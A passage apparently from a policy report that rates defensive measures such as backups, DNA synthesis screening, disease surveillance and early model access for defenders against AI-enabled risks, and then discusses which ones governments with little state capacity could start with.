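|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups and manual fallback | No | No | No | Partly |
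| Protective equipment and air disinfection | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Basic software security | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Disease surveillance | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| DNA synthesis screening | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Finding and patching flaws | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Crisis response plans for AI | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Early model access for defenders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

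Closed weights and slow spread overlap, so the table penalises the last two measures twice. Without the closed-weights column, those two would tie and the others would stay in the same order. Patching is rated "partly" for cooperation because defenders can do much of the work with open models.

Every measure needs some state capacity, as do several frontier policies. A government with few staff could start with the measures in the first three rows, since businesses, hospitals and schools can do much of that work themselves. It would need more than one of them, because air filters help against a virus, while restoring a hospital's records takes backups.
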